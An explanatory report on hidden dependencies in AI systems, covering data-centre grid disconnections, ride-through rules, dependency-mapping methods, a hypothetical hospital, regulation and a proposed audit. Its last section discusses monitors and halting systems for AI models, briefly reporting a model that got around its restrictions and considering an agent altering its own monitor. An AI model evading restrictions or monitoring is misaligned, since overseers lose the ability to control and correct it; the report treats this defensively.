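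Filling these gaps takes little energy. Each one needs 120 MW for 0.3 seconds, or 10 kilowatt-hours, so a battery or capacitor with little storage would be enough if it could deliver the power quickly. Software can also keep the chips busy with useless calculations during the wait. That needs no new equipment, but in this example it would waste an average of 18 MW, or 6% of the cluster's peak demand.

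If a training job crashes, all its chips may stop at once, and the grid loses 300 MW of demand without any fault on a line. A ride-through rule does not help because the voltage was normal, and only limits on how fast a site may change its demand would.

NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" among its reasons for acting on computing sites. It does not attribute them to AI training in particular, and no public measurement shows how much training contributes.

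### NERC's alert of May 2026

In September 2025, NERC asked grid companies how they dealt with large computing sites, and found that most lacked adequate procedures. On 4 May 2026 it issued a stronger alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which sets out seven actions for grid companies:

1. Collect detailed data for computer models of each site.
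2. Study how much computing demand an area can take on, or suddenly lose, before the grid becomes unstable.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its electrical settings or takes on a very different use, such as AI training in a former crypto mine.
4. Test new sites, if possible by moving the voltage 10% up and down with the computers running.
5. Make sure that routine faults do not cut off computing sites, and work with their owners on ride-through.
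6. Install recorders that capture what a site does during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication between grid control rooms and the sites.

The data for the first action include UPS settings, the voltage and delay at which a site reconnects, how fast its demand can rise and fall, the split between computers and cooling, and any on-site generation. Planners should also ask what the site is used for and, if it mixes AI training, answering users' requests, and other work, the percentage for each. With those answers, the next investigation could establish AI's share.

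The alert's request for the speed of change in demand, in megawatts per minute, works for a site starting up, but that measure could hide a drop of 120 MW at a training cluster that reverses within a second. The request for data on the site's dynamic behaviour, which can include power oscillations, is more useful in that case.

The fifth action aims to prevent loss of demand after routine faults, but its definition leaves out reductions that customers start themselves, as happened in Virginia. For these, the alert asks grid companies to work with customers "where possible", up to the limits of the equipment.

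The alert does not require companies to carry out the seven actions and sets no penalty for ignoring them, although the July update says companies "must implement" them. Companies only had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress by 3 August. The alert went to grid companies and not to data centres, which NERC's standards do not yet cover.

### Ride-through rules in Texas and PJM

Texas has the first binding grid-wide rule requiring data centres to stay connected through voltage dips of specified depth and length. State regulators approved it on 9 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares it with the other proposals. A data centre may draw less power from the grid during a deep dip, but must return to above 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Cooling equipment may drop out if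 the voltage falls below 35% of normal. According to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*, the rule also covers the return to normal operation, so that demand does not climb too quickly.

The voltage requirement exempts most existing data centres, because it doesn't cover sites that were running or had approval to draw power by 14 November 2025, or that had signed a connection agreement before then. The full requirement for dips to between 50% and 80% of normal voltage applies only from 1 January 2028.

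PJM filed a similar proposal with FERC on 16 November 2026, after a June order in which the commission criticised PJM's lack of ride-through and ramp-rate rules. It covers sites of 50 MW or more, including existing ones, which would have a year to comply after the proposed start on 16 January 2027. Covering existing sites is the most important difference from Texas, because PJM's grid already supplies 10,000 MW of this demand. PJM says compliance would have reduced the effects of the July event. In early 2027, it plans to develop limits on how fast sites may change their demand.

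| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force since 1 August | Back above 90% of demand within 2 seconds of the voltage recovering |
| PJM | Filed with FERC | The same 2 seconds, for old and new sites |
| MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest | Draft in September | Back above 90% within 1 second |
| Dominion, within PJM | Utility's own requirement | Ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each |
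| American Electric Power, within PJM | Utility's own requirement | Ride through at least two voltage excursions in a row |

The curves in the first three rows each describe a single voltage dip, but the Virginia sites failed after several. Dominion's requirement covers repeated dips, since both the 2024 and the 2026 events had six. A site set to disconnect at the third dip would fail that requirement but could still meet American Electric Power's minimum of two. A rule therefore has to specify the number and spacing of dips as well as their depth.

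### The federal standards

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest transfer, FERC ordered NERC to file reliability standards for computing sites by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. Unlike the alert, standards become enforceable once FERC approves them.

In August, NERC opened five drafts for comment (NERC, 2026). Three were new standards, on connection studies and modelling data, on operating data and communications, and on protection and monitoring. The other two revised existing rules for connecting sites to the grid. On 15 October, Patel (2026) reported in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the package had passed its final industry ballot. On 2 December, Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC had submitted its proposals to FERC in November,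 ahead of the deadline. FERC still has to approve them.

This first set of standards will not require data centres to ride through a dip. Wharton expects a national minimum to follow in 2027. If the standards had been in force in July, data centres could still legally have disconnected from the grid as they did, though PJM would have had better models and records of them.

The rules will also miss smaller sites. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC first proposed to register sites from 20 MW, but the version that went to the ballot covers only sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. A hundred 40 MW sites with identical UPS settings could drop 4,000 MW together, more than the whole July event, and none of them would have to register. The higher threshold exempts many ordinary company data centres, and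 most new AI sites are far above it, so it is a reasonable starting point if grid companies watch for clusters of smaller sites.

### The industry's case

Savalia accepts that data centres need to change and mostly argues about how. He writes that no single setting was wrong. Each operator chose cautious settings because a UPS that switches to battery too readily costs its owner almost nothing, while a rack of servers that loses power can be very expensive. The industry then copied the same designs from campus to campus, so sites that each behaved sensibly all left the grid together. In fault-tree terms, thousands of separate UPS units have a large shared fraction.

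To ride through a voltage dip, a data centre must let the disturbance reach further into the building than present designs allow. Some sites only need new settings. Others need changes to firmware that suppliers never designed to be adjusted this way, or new equipment that takes years to plan and install. Some existing sites cannot comply. Operators would also have to share their protection settings, install recorders and run voltage tests with live computers. Savalia gives no total cost, so readers cannot tell from his commentary whether PJM's one-year deadline is realistic.

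He also wants utilities to publish their reclosing practice, because data centres cannot otherwise set their counters to match it. Dominion's six-dip requirement partly does this by telling customers what to expect. He wants planners to ask what each site can do before they assume the worst. If a site's settings are in doubt, guidance from the Texas grid operator has planners assume that it disconnects when the voltage is below 75% for 20 milliseconds and does not reconnect during the simulation. Planners model a site more favourably if its owner documents better behaviour, which gives owners a reason to share their settings.

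The same dispute arose over wind and solar farms, whose electronics also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. Savalia points out that mandatory standards followed, and he expects the same for data centres. NERC counted two customer-initiated load losses above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many above 100 MW, so voluntary action has not yet reversed the trend.

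The equipment that lets data centres disconnect abruptly could also help the grid. In June, FERC told six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large customers, including options for sites willing to cut their demand on request. A data centre that can switch to its own generators in a fraction of a second is well suited to this, provided that the grid operator chooses when it switches and the site returns gradually. Savalia thinks agreeing to such cuts is now the fastest way for a new site to get power, but he doubts that grid operators will trust these offers while data centres still disconnect without warning.

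## Methods for finding hidden dependencies

Before July 2024, the Virginia utility knew its own reclosing delay and the data-centre operators knew how their dip counters worked, but nobody had compared the two. Many dependencies stay hidden because each half of the link is in a different organisation's records. Methods for finding them range from asking staff to switching off the power, and each misses some dependencies.

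### Interviews and site visits

The US Department of Homeland Security has assessed infrastructure dependencies on a large scale since 2009, in a voluntary programme that examines one region at a time. *Assessing Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies* (Breor, 2018) describes the procedure, which typically takes a year. Analysts ask local partners what they need to know, choose the systems and sites that matter most, and visit some of them. There they check the utility connections and ask the operator standard questions about what stops if the site loses power, water or communications, how soon it stops, and how long the backup lasts.

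The visits produce a bottom-up picture, starting from single facilities. A top-down analysis starts from the whole network, for example with a grid model that shows which districts lose power when a substation fails. Breor combines the two, using the grid model to find the outage area and the site data to see how the facilities inside it would cope. The *Regional Resiliency Assessment Program Dependency Analysis Framework* also gives priority to combining them. It comes from Argonne National Laboratory, the government research centre that supplied much of the method. If two hospitals each report a contract for emergency diesel, only someone with both answers will notice that the same haulier has promised to serve both on the same night.

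Argonne used 3,174 facility surveys, which the department carried out in less than four years, to study backup power across the country (*Onsite and Electric Power Backup Capabilities at Critical Infrastructure Facilities*, 2016). The regional programme, run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers buildings much more thoroughly than software. Its first 100 projects included 550 site assessments but only 51 cyber assessments, according to CISA's *Methodology for Assessing Regional Infrastructure Resilience* (2021).

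Companies also use interviews to find dependencies in software. Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, surveyed hundreds of the people responsible for its services when it set out to remove circular dependencies, in which two systems each need the other.

An interview can reveal only what the interviewee knows. A site manager can name the electricity supplier but probably not the company that provides that supplier's control software. To capture logical dependencies, Petit and Lewis propose that assessors also collect staffing requirements, budgets, training details and partnership arrangements. At a robotaxi company, this should lead assessors to ask how many remote staff are available in a blackout.

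The choice of sites is another weak point. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* reports that early federal surveys of critical assets often lacked rigour and gave inconsistent results, and that policy has since shifted its focus from assets to functions. For an AI system, this means identifying everything needed to keep the service running, including suppliers without prominent facilities.

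### Supplier registers

A supplier register lists, for each contract, the supplier, the service, the activities that rely on it and how hard it would be to replace. The EU requires banks to keep one. A register is more useful when it also covers the suppliers' own suppliers, because a company that appears in two supply chains may be a shared dependency.

The work of tracing subcontractors grows quickly with depth. A firm with 50 suppliers that have 20 subcontractors each has 1,000 entries at the second level and, at the same rate, 20,000 at the third. Most firms can trace only a few critical services that far. One cloud provider may also sign contracts through several subsidiaries, so a search for repeated names misses the shared provider unless the register uses a standard company code.

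In 2024, Europe's financial supervisors ran a trial collection of these registers. Only 6.5% of the nearly 1,000 they analysed passed all 116 data-quality checks, although half of the others failed fewer than five. The checks covered problems such as missing fields and invalid codes, so a register could pass and still leave out a supplier.

Even an accurate supplier register mostly lists companies rather than places. Two suppliers may use the same cloud provider in different regions, or different providers whose cables share a trench. The register also omits anything without a contract, such as free software or a free public service that a program calls.

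### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components inside a program, ideally with the dependencies between them. A tool generates it from the program's code. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, a company with good SBOMs can search them for every product that contains that component.

Tools that list a software project's components produce different lists. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three popular ones on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects by comparing their lists with lockfiles, which record the exact version of every component a project installs.

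| Tool | JavaScript components found | Rust components found |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 33% | 84% |
| Syft | 44% | 100% |
| cdxgen | 99% | 99% |

Much of the JavaScript gap comes from a design choice in Trivy and Syft, which try to leave out components used only for building and testing, though neither does so consistently. Two other results matter more for mapping dependencies. Without a lockfile, Trivy and Syft produced an empty list, which a careless reader could take to mean that the program has no dependencies. All three tools also left the supplier field blank for every component, so nobody could use these lists to find products that share a supplier.

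Published SBOMs also often lack the links between components. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, examined 77,092 readable SBOMs and found that 52.9% omitted the field for these links. Including those with almost no usable links, 61.7% gave no informative map. One automated project had produced nearly half of the files, and without them the second figure falls to 53.7%. Treating a missing link as proof of independence can hide serious flaws. In a small test with 18 SBOMs, a scoring system that did this suppressed five of 14 confirmed instances of flaws that attackers already exploit, including one of Log4Shell, the 2021 vulnerability in a logging component. CycloneDX, the most common format, lets an author declare whether a list is complete, but only 59 of 61,691 files in that format did so.

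An AI bill of materials adds the model's origin, licence, training data and known limitations to a software bill of materials. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated an AI bill of materials for each of 97,940 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100 and the best was 69. Every bill had the required technical fields, but only 39% named a dataset, and only 211 had a meaningful description of the model. A field raises the score if it is filled in, even if the content is wrong.

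These bills cover models that people can download. A company that rents a model through an API has no repository to scan and depends on what the developer chooses to disclose. Even a perfect bill would leave out things a product needs while it runs, such as the cloud region, the login service and the people on call, because it describes only what is inside the product. Prado and colleagues deliberately left these runtime dependencies out of their study.

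### Tracing calls between services

Large online systems consist of hundreds or thousands of small programs, called services, that send each other requests. Tracing software gives each incoming request an identifier, which every service passes on with its own calls. Records with the same identifier show the path of one request, and combining many paths gives a map of which services call which, based on actual calls rather than interviews.

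The map is still incomplete. Recording everything would cost too much, so companies record only a sample. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) reports that a trace at Meta may start deep inside the system or stop early. The records can also contradict each other. DOCC Lab's *Characterizing microservice architectures* reports that in the 2021 data released by the Chinese company Alibaba, only 58% of traces remained after researchers discarded the inconsistent ones. A repair method raised that to 84%. For the 2022 data, the figures were 86% and 99%.

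Engineers at TikTok measured another kind of gap in the map. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 673 of 1,133 services lost the identifier at least once. Typically, one service queues a task and another picks it up without the identifier. The task still gets done, so no test fails, but the next call appears on the map with no origin. Some calls, such as scheduled maintenance, really do start without a user request. Of 1,088 suspicious calls that the engineers inspected, 53% had no user request behind them or were detached on purpose, and only 16% had lost their identifier.

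Fixing one such break took an engineer a median of 90 minutes, so fixing a single break in each of the 673 services would have taken about 1,000 hours. Dang and colleagues used an AI agent for these repairs. It replays real traffic, finds where in the code the identifier disappears, edits the code and replays the traffic to check the repair. Over 112 days, the share of calls with a break that needed fixing fell from 20.1% to 8.6%.

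Tracing does not follow dependencies beyond the company's own systems, so a rented model appears as a single component, however many suppliers are behind it. Tracing also does not show electricity or staff. It misses connections that the system uses only in emergencies until the first emergency, so it is weakest for fallbacks.

### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection reveals some hidden dependencies. Engineers write down what they expect, for instance that a chatbot will keep answering if its search engine fails. They then cut the connection to the search engine for a limited group of users and record anything unexpected and when it happened.

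Some dependencies appear only when a system has to start from nothing. Meta (2022) warned that engineers who fix only the dependencies they know about can leave circular ones undetected. Its BellJar tests rebuild a service in an isolated environment that contains only the tools on an approved list. If the rebuild fails, the service needs something that is not on the list.

Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) explains that the company has since gone further and begun testing its data centres for a total loss of power without warning. According to sysdesign-wiki, a site that summarises engineering posts, Meta cut the power to large live regions, including some that run AI, and had to deal with circular dependencies when the control plane restarted.

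Google used a gentler method with Chubby, an internal service that other programs use to coordinate with each other. Chubby failed so rarely that teams began to build products that could not work without it. If Chubby exceeded its promised reliability in a given quarter, Google briefly shut it down on purpose, which exposed those products.

Drills find hidden dependencies only in the failures that people are willing to simulate. On 4 October 2021, Facebook disconnected its own data centres by mistake and was offline for about six hours. *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* (2021), a network engineer's blog post, collects reports from Twitter that staff could not get into buildings because the doors depended on unreachable servers. They also could not use Zoom or Google Docs, because they signed in to both through Facebook. The company had run large drills for years, but it said afterwards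 that none had simulated the loss of its whole internal network.

Combinations of failures are even harder to test. A system with 30 dependencies needs 30 drills to test each one alone and 435 to test every pair, which would take more than eight years at one drill a week. Hospitals and robotaxi fleets also cannot cause failures on purpose as freely as a social network can, because those failures could harm patients or other drivers.

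### Studying past incidents

Reports of other organisations' outages often include details that nobody would have thought to ask about. In an account for @Scale, Meta's engineering conference, the company's engineers describe stopping one coordination system in a single data centre. This also stopped the scheduler, the program that starts and stops all other programs. The engineers could not reverse the change in the usual way, because that required the scheduler, so they used tools from the BellJar project to get it running again.

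GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, including its own, classifies circular dependencies by how easy they are to find, according to sysdesign-wiki. In the easy case, a repair script downloads a file from the service it is supposed to repair, which a colleague can spot by reading the script. In a harder case, the script calls a tool that silently checks GitHub for updates whenever it starts.

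One organisation's records contain too few failures to rely on. If two cables share a trench and a digger cuts both about once in 20 years, five years of records have only a 23% chance of including such a cut (1 − 0.95⁵). The records of 20 similar organisations over five years would almost certainly include at least one, but that helps only if they publish the cause. Baidu, for example, had not explained the Wuhan stoppage five months later.

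### A hospital with two suppliers

A hypothetical hospital's emergency department uses an AI assistant to turn the triage nurse's notes into a short summary with a suggested urgency. A second assistant, from another company and using a different developer's model, is on standby in case the first fails. The hospital's risk list marks the assistant as fully backed up. The IT team checks this by starting at the ward and working outwards.

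Interviews come first on the ward. Everyone already knew that both assistants run on the same tablets and Wi-Fi. The official last resort is a paper form, but half of the night shift joined after the hospital stopped using it and has never filled one in.

**Software and models.** The two bills of materials share one open-source component, which expands medical abbreviations. The team notes it because a flaw in it could affect both assistants, though such a flaw is unlikely to take both down at once. The assistants use separate models.

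According to the supplier register, the first company runs its service with a large cloud provider. The second uses a small hosting firm that looks independent, but when the team asks for the firm's subcontractors, it finds the same cloud provider. The register does not give regions. But both contracts require patient data to stay in the country, and the provider has only one region there, so both assistants run in the same region.

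**Login.** After reading about the AWS and Facebook outages, the team decides to check logins. It traces outgoing calls from the hospital's network and sees that both assistants contact the same identity company whenever a nurse signs in. The hospital bought that service itself years ago for staff email, so neither assistant's entry in the register mentions it.

**Cables.** The hospital has internet lines from two carriers, which enter the building on opposite sides. The carriers decline to share their route maps, so a facilities engineer walks the routes and finds that the lines meet in a manhole 300 metres away. The second carrier rents space in the first one's duct, and both lines run through it to the same exchange.

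In the drill, the team blocks the login service for an hour on a quiet Tuesday morning, with extra staff and paper forms at hand. Nurses who are already signed in can keep working until their tablets lock after 15 idle minutes. After 40 minutes, almost nobody can use either assistant. The drill reveals no new link, but it is the first method to measure how long the hospital has before most staff lose access to the assistants.

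| Shared item | Why it was hidden | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | It sat behind a subcontractor, and the register had no locations | Supplier register, read with the privacy clauses |
| Login service | The hospital had bought it for another purpose | Call tracing, prompted by past incidents |
| Fibre route | The carriers kept their maps private | Site visit |

Suppose each assistant is available 99.5% of the time, so each is down for about 44 hours a year. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once for about 13 minutes a year (0.005 × 0.005 of a year). But if the region fails for six hours a year, the login service for four and the shared fibre for two, the hospital would lose both assistants for about 12 hours a year, 55 times as long.

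Storing emergency accounts on the hospital's own servers would be a cheap way to prevent the four hours of login failure. Moving the second assistant requires finding another cloud provider with a region in the country, and a third internet line needs its own trench or a radio link. Training the night shift on the paper form takes an afternoon and helps in all three cases, so it makes sense to do that first.

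### Why maps go stale

If 1% of the entries on a map change each week, only 59% are still correct after a year (0.99⁵²). Software changes faster than that in some companies. Huye and colleagues found that Meta added and retired services every day without central coordination, because each team controls its own. Contracts hardly change, so a register based on them can miss changes in what suppliers depend on. The hospital's second supplier could move to another hosting firm next month without breaking its contract or telling anyone, and the register would stay the same.

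Automation helps where software can observe the link. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) builds its map from traces because manually kept documents record the intended connections but can miss retries, fallbacks and background jobs. Traces won't show that a carrier has moved its cable, so for links like that the hospital can repeat the site visit or ask the carriers for notice before any route change.

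Sometimes nobody is responsible for maintaining the dependency map. CISA notes that risks arising between organisations do not "belong" to anyone, which makes them far harder to assess and prepare for.

### Why suppliers withhold information

Security is the most defensible reason for keeping dependencies private. A map of cable routes and substations is also a list of targets, and after drones hit three AWS sites in March 2026, cloud companies have a good argument for withholding exact addresses. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A list of subcontractors can reveal a supplier's costs or show its customers whom they could hire directly, and AI developers compete partly on how they obtain and arrange their chips. CISA cites both reasons and adds that companies lack the staff to collect and analyse the information. Some suppliers have also signed confidentiality agreements with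 their own suppliers that prevent them from answering.

A customer often needs much less than the full map. The hospital only needs to know whether the cables share a duct, not where they run, and a neutral engineer could check both carriers' maps in confidence and answer yes or no. United States law provides similar confidentiality for critical infrastructure. When companies voluntarily give the government certain information, it is protected from public-records requests, and regulators may not use it against them.

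A customer can often learn where a supplier's service runs, without asking the supplier, by looking up the service's internet address. AWS, for example, publishes which addresses belong to which region. This works poorly when the service's traffic passes through a company like Cloudflare, because the address is then Cloudflare's.

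## What a dependency audit of an advanced AI system would contain

The hospital with two AI assistants found their shared dependencies because its staff decided to look. A dependency audit does this systematically by checking what a system relies on, which of those dependencies its backups share, and what happens when each one fails. No law requires such an audit for AI systems in general, but European laws already require parts of it in some industries.

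### What the law already requires

Finance has the most detailed rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires the supplier registers, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies, exchanges and other financial firms. *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, a guide by Huertas and Schmidt of the law firm PwC Legal, lists what a contract for a critical function must contain. The supplier must disclose where it processes data and which important subcontractors it uses, accept audits, commit to backup arrangements and help the customer move elsewhere.

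DORA also lets three EU supervisors oversee important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The supervisors can inspect these companies and impose recurring fines. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using a supplier.

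ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities chose the providers. They started from financial firms' registers of suppliers, then assessed how much the financial system relies on each supplier and how easily customers could replace it. A supplier missing from the registers would therefore be hard to notice, and the 2024 trial collection showed that the registers can be patchy. Besides cloud providers, the list includes the data-centre landlords Equinix and Interxion and the telecoms companies Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange. The landlords matter because two cloud providers that rent space in the same building are a poor backup for each other.

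No specialist AI developer is on the list, so a bank has a supervised supplier if it rents an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud but not if it rents the same model from OpenAI. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that regulators at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 signalled that DORA's oversight could eventually reach AI developers. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) goes further and reports that they expect this to happen. In October, Constantin's *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (2026) reported that supervisors had started to question banks about AI agents and recovery plans.

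Regulators have reason to look at suppliers, because the first annual incident report under DORA attributes a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). How far their powers extend is less clear. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that they could have limited control over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. That matters because a failure in the US can affect customers elsewhere. During the AWS outage of October 2025, some customers in other regions could not sign in while a database in Virginia was unreachable.

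Britain's rules for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. Within a year of designation, a supplier must map the people, technology and outside services behind each important service. It must also test severe scenarios. These requirements come closer to a dependency audit than a customer's register does, because the supplier knows its own dependencies best. But they apply only to designated suppliers and only to their services to finance.

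The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers energy, transport, health, water, food and several other sectors. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to name their critical entities, and each entity has nine months from its notification to assess its risks. The assessment must cover the entity's dependence on other sectors and their dependence on it, and an AI audit would need to cover both. The directive exempts digital infrastructure, including cloud and data-centre companies, from most of these duties because a separate cybersecurity law applies to them. A water company has to consider what it would do without its cloud provider, but AI developers are not a listed sector.

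The EU AI Act says little about dependencies. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that controls safety in a power grid, require resilience to faults and list backups as one way to achieve it, but they don't require anyone to check whether a backup could fail from the same cause as the original. Customer-service chatbots are usually not high-risk, and road vehicles mostly fall under separate approval rules.

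The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has revised the timetable. Parliament and the member states had both backed 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and within two days if critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption. A blocked street that clears by midnight would not count as such a disruption, though an ambulance delay that injured a patient could count as a serious incident on other grounds. Developers of the most powerful general models have had a duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. For these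 developers too, the law mainly covers dependencies after they have caused harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices for models under the Act.

### The seven basic items

The audit below uses DORA's inventory, the British mapping duty and the directive's two-way questions, and adds tests that none of them requires for AI systems.

| Item | Question | Evidence to demand | Pass test |
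|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | What does the system need, down to the third layer of suppliers? | Register, component lists, call traces, site visits | A sample of real requests turns up nothing that the list omits |
| Shared causes | What do the service and its backup have in common? | Locations, logins, power, cable routes and models for both | No single failure stops both, or the operator has accepted the exception in writing |
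| Loss of each item | What happens in the first minute, hour and day? | Written predictions and drill records | The drill matches the prediction |
| Human help | How many requests arrive on a very bad day, and who answers? | Requests per machine in past incidents, staff free for each type of request | Waits stay under a set limit when every machine in the area needs help |
| Restart | Can staff restart without the failed service? | Written order, with tools and logins stored elsewhere | Staff rebuild the service from nothing in a drill |
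| Harm to others | Who suffers if the system stops? | Where machines stop, and which users have no alternative | A full stop leaves roads clear and urgent users with another way to get help |
| Notice | How do emergency services learn of a stoppage? | Contact lists and call logs | In an unannounced test, a dispatcher quickly reaches a person who can act |

An inventory that listed everything would be unmanageable. For the earlier firm with 50 suppliers, three layers add up to 21,050 entries. But if only five of the suppliers could stop the service within a day, and each supplier at any level has three subcontractors that could do the same to it, an inventory limited to these critical suppliers has 5 + 15 + 45 = 65 entries. The auditor should check a few of the excluded suppliers, because some may have been misjudged.

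An audit can rank a component too low if its internal label reflects only its main purpose. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty code change in July 2025 to a control cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. The cluster also managed some of the models that customers were using, so ChatGPT's search function returned many more errors for about 35 minutes.

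Suppliers may also refuse to answer. During one OpenAI outage that affected 18 components, the company said it was working with a "downstream infrastructure provider" but did not name it, according to the technology news site btw.media. A customer could not have listed that provider in its inventory from OpenAI's statement. The auditor should record a refusal as a finding, since a blank cell is easy to misread as "no dependency". Unapproved tools also leave gaps in the inventory, so interviews have to ask about AI systems that staff use at work without any formal review, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI.

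When checking for shared causes of failure, the auditor should ask who can switch the system to its backup, because a backup in a different place may still depend on the company that failed. On 26 December 2024, a power failure in a cloud provider's data centre disrupted OpenAI's services for hours. OpenAI had copies of its databases around the world, but it explained afterwards that only the provider could switch over a whole region's databases, and had to do so by hand. OpenAI and the provider moved some of the databases, but services recovered fully only after the provider had restored the region.

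A drill should include slow failures as well as complete ones. For example, a server that can handle 100 requests at once, each taking half a second, completes 200 a second. If one request in ten calls an outside database that stops answering, and those requests wait 30 seconds before giving up, the average request takes 3.45 seconds and the server completes only 29 a second. The server loses 85% of its capacity even though nine requests in ten don't use the database. If the database refused connections immediately instead, the other requests would be almost unaffected.

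The drill should also establish whether the system fails open, carrying on without a check it cannot perform, or fails closed, stopping until the check is available. If a company's fraud check is down, for example, a system that fails open approves every payment and one that fails closed approves none. Public notices rarely include this information. btw.media points out that a provider's recovery notice does not show how many customers' programs failed open, failed closed, retried or quietly switched to a weaker model.

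The evidence on human help is often confidential. Waymo, for example, does not publish how many requests its cars send or how many staff cover each city, so an outside reader cannot work out whether it would pass. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could. The number of staff needed is roughly

machines × requests per machine per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

and the auditor should put in figures from the worst day on record, plus some spare staff to keep the queue short.

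A restart plan fails if the repair depends on the component that broke. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI rolled out new monitoring software to improve reliability, and all its services failed or slowed for up to four hours and 22 minutes. OpenAI found that the software had overloaded the control planes of its computing clusters, and engineers needed those control planes to remove the software. A plan should also limit how fast systems come back. In March 2026, an OpenAI scheduling system ran a large batch of queued infrastructure actions at once. OpenAI reported that this temporarily reduced available capacity and caused about 30 minutes of errors and delays.

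To assess notice to emergency services, an audit can use the 30-second standard in California's AB 1777 for reaching a human at a robotaxi company. The auditor should also measure the time until the machine has moved. When many machines stop, the operator should warn emergency services and give the machines' positions before the calls start.

### When the safeguards fail

The dependencies covered so far would also apply to a payment system or a railway, but advanced AI adds others meant to keep the model under control. Developers and large users monitor what a model does, often with a second model that reads its actions and raises an alarm. They also keep logs to reconstruct events and need a way to halt the model. All of these controls run on computers and require a network and a login.

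If a model and its monitor run in the same cloud region and the region fails, both stop, so the model doesn't run unwatched. The greater danger is that the monitor fails alone. Moving it to a separate cloud makes that more likely, unless the model has to stop when the monitor disappears. Sharing a login service is more dangerous, because if engineers sign in to the halting system through the same service as everything else, a login failure can leave a model running that nobody can stop. Permissions also need to be separated, so that an agent that can change settings across a company's cloud account can't change those of its own monitor.

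OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halting service, made public in November 2026, that tracks the company's research jobs, can pause them, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a job needs permission each time it requests more output from the model, and the system refuses once staff or a monitor have marked the job as stopped. Control Room also fails closed, meaning that if it breaks, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses requests from every job until it is working again.

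OpenAI had practical reasons to build a way to stop its AI systems. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions a model that got around its restrictions and an alert that did not lead to the expected stop. An alarm is only useful if it reaches something that can act on it, so the audit should test the whole route from the first sign of trouble to the final action.

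The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene, so they exclude most of that route. In the earlier example, an agent made 120 changes while an engineer spent ten minutes confirming an alarm. The agent could make at most seven more during the halt itself. OpenAI also lets its monitors pause jobs automatically, which removes the ten-minute delay but will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

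If an AI system fails closed, every job stops when its halting system goes down, which at 99.9% availability is nearly nine hours a year. A research lab can usually accept that, but a hospital that relies on a model to summarise emergency notes may not be able to, and a delivery robot that stops on a road crossing because its monitor has crashed creates a new danger. Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs. According to 凤凰网, the company's services for customers run on a more centralised design with their own procedures for taking a model offline. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI monitors models across most internal and external uses. The published descriptions do not cover what happens to a customer's agent when the monitoring fails.

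A sensible rule for public services could be that when monitoring fails, an agent can keep reading and answering but can't spend money, delete data or change settings. Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar approach called bounded deployment, which includes narrow permissions, ways to undo changes and human approval for important steps. The operator has to set how long reduced service can last before a full stop, and a drill has to show that the switch works.

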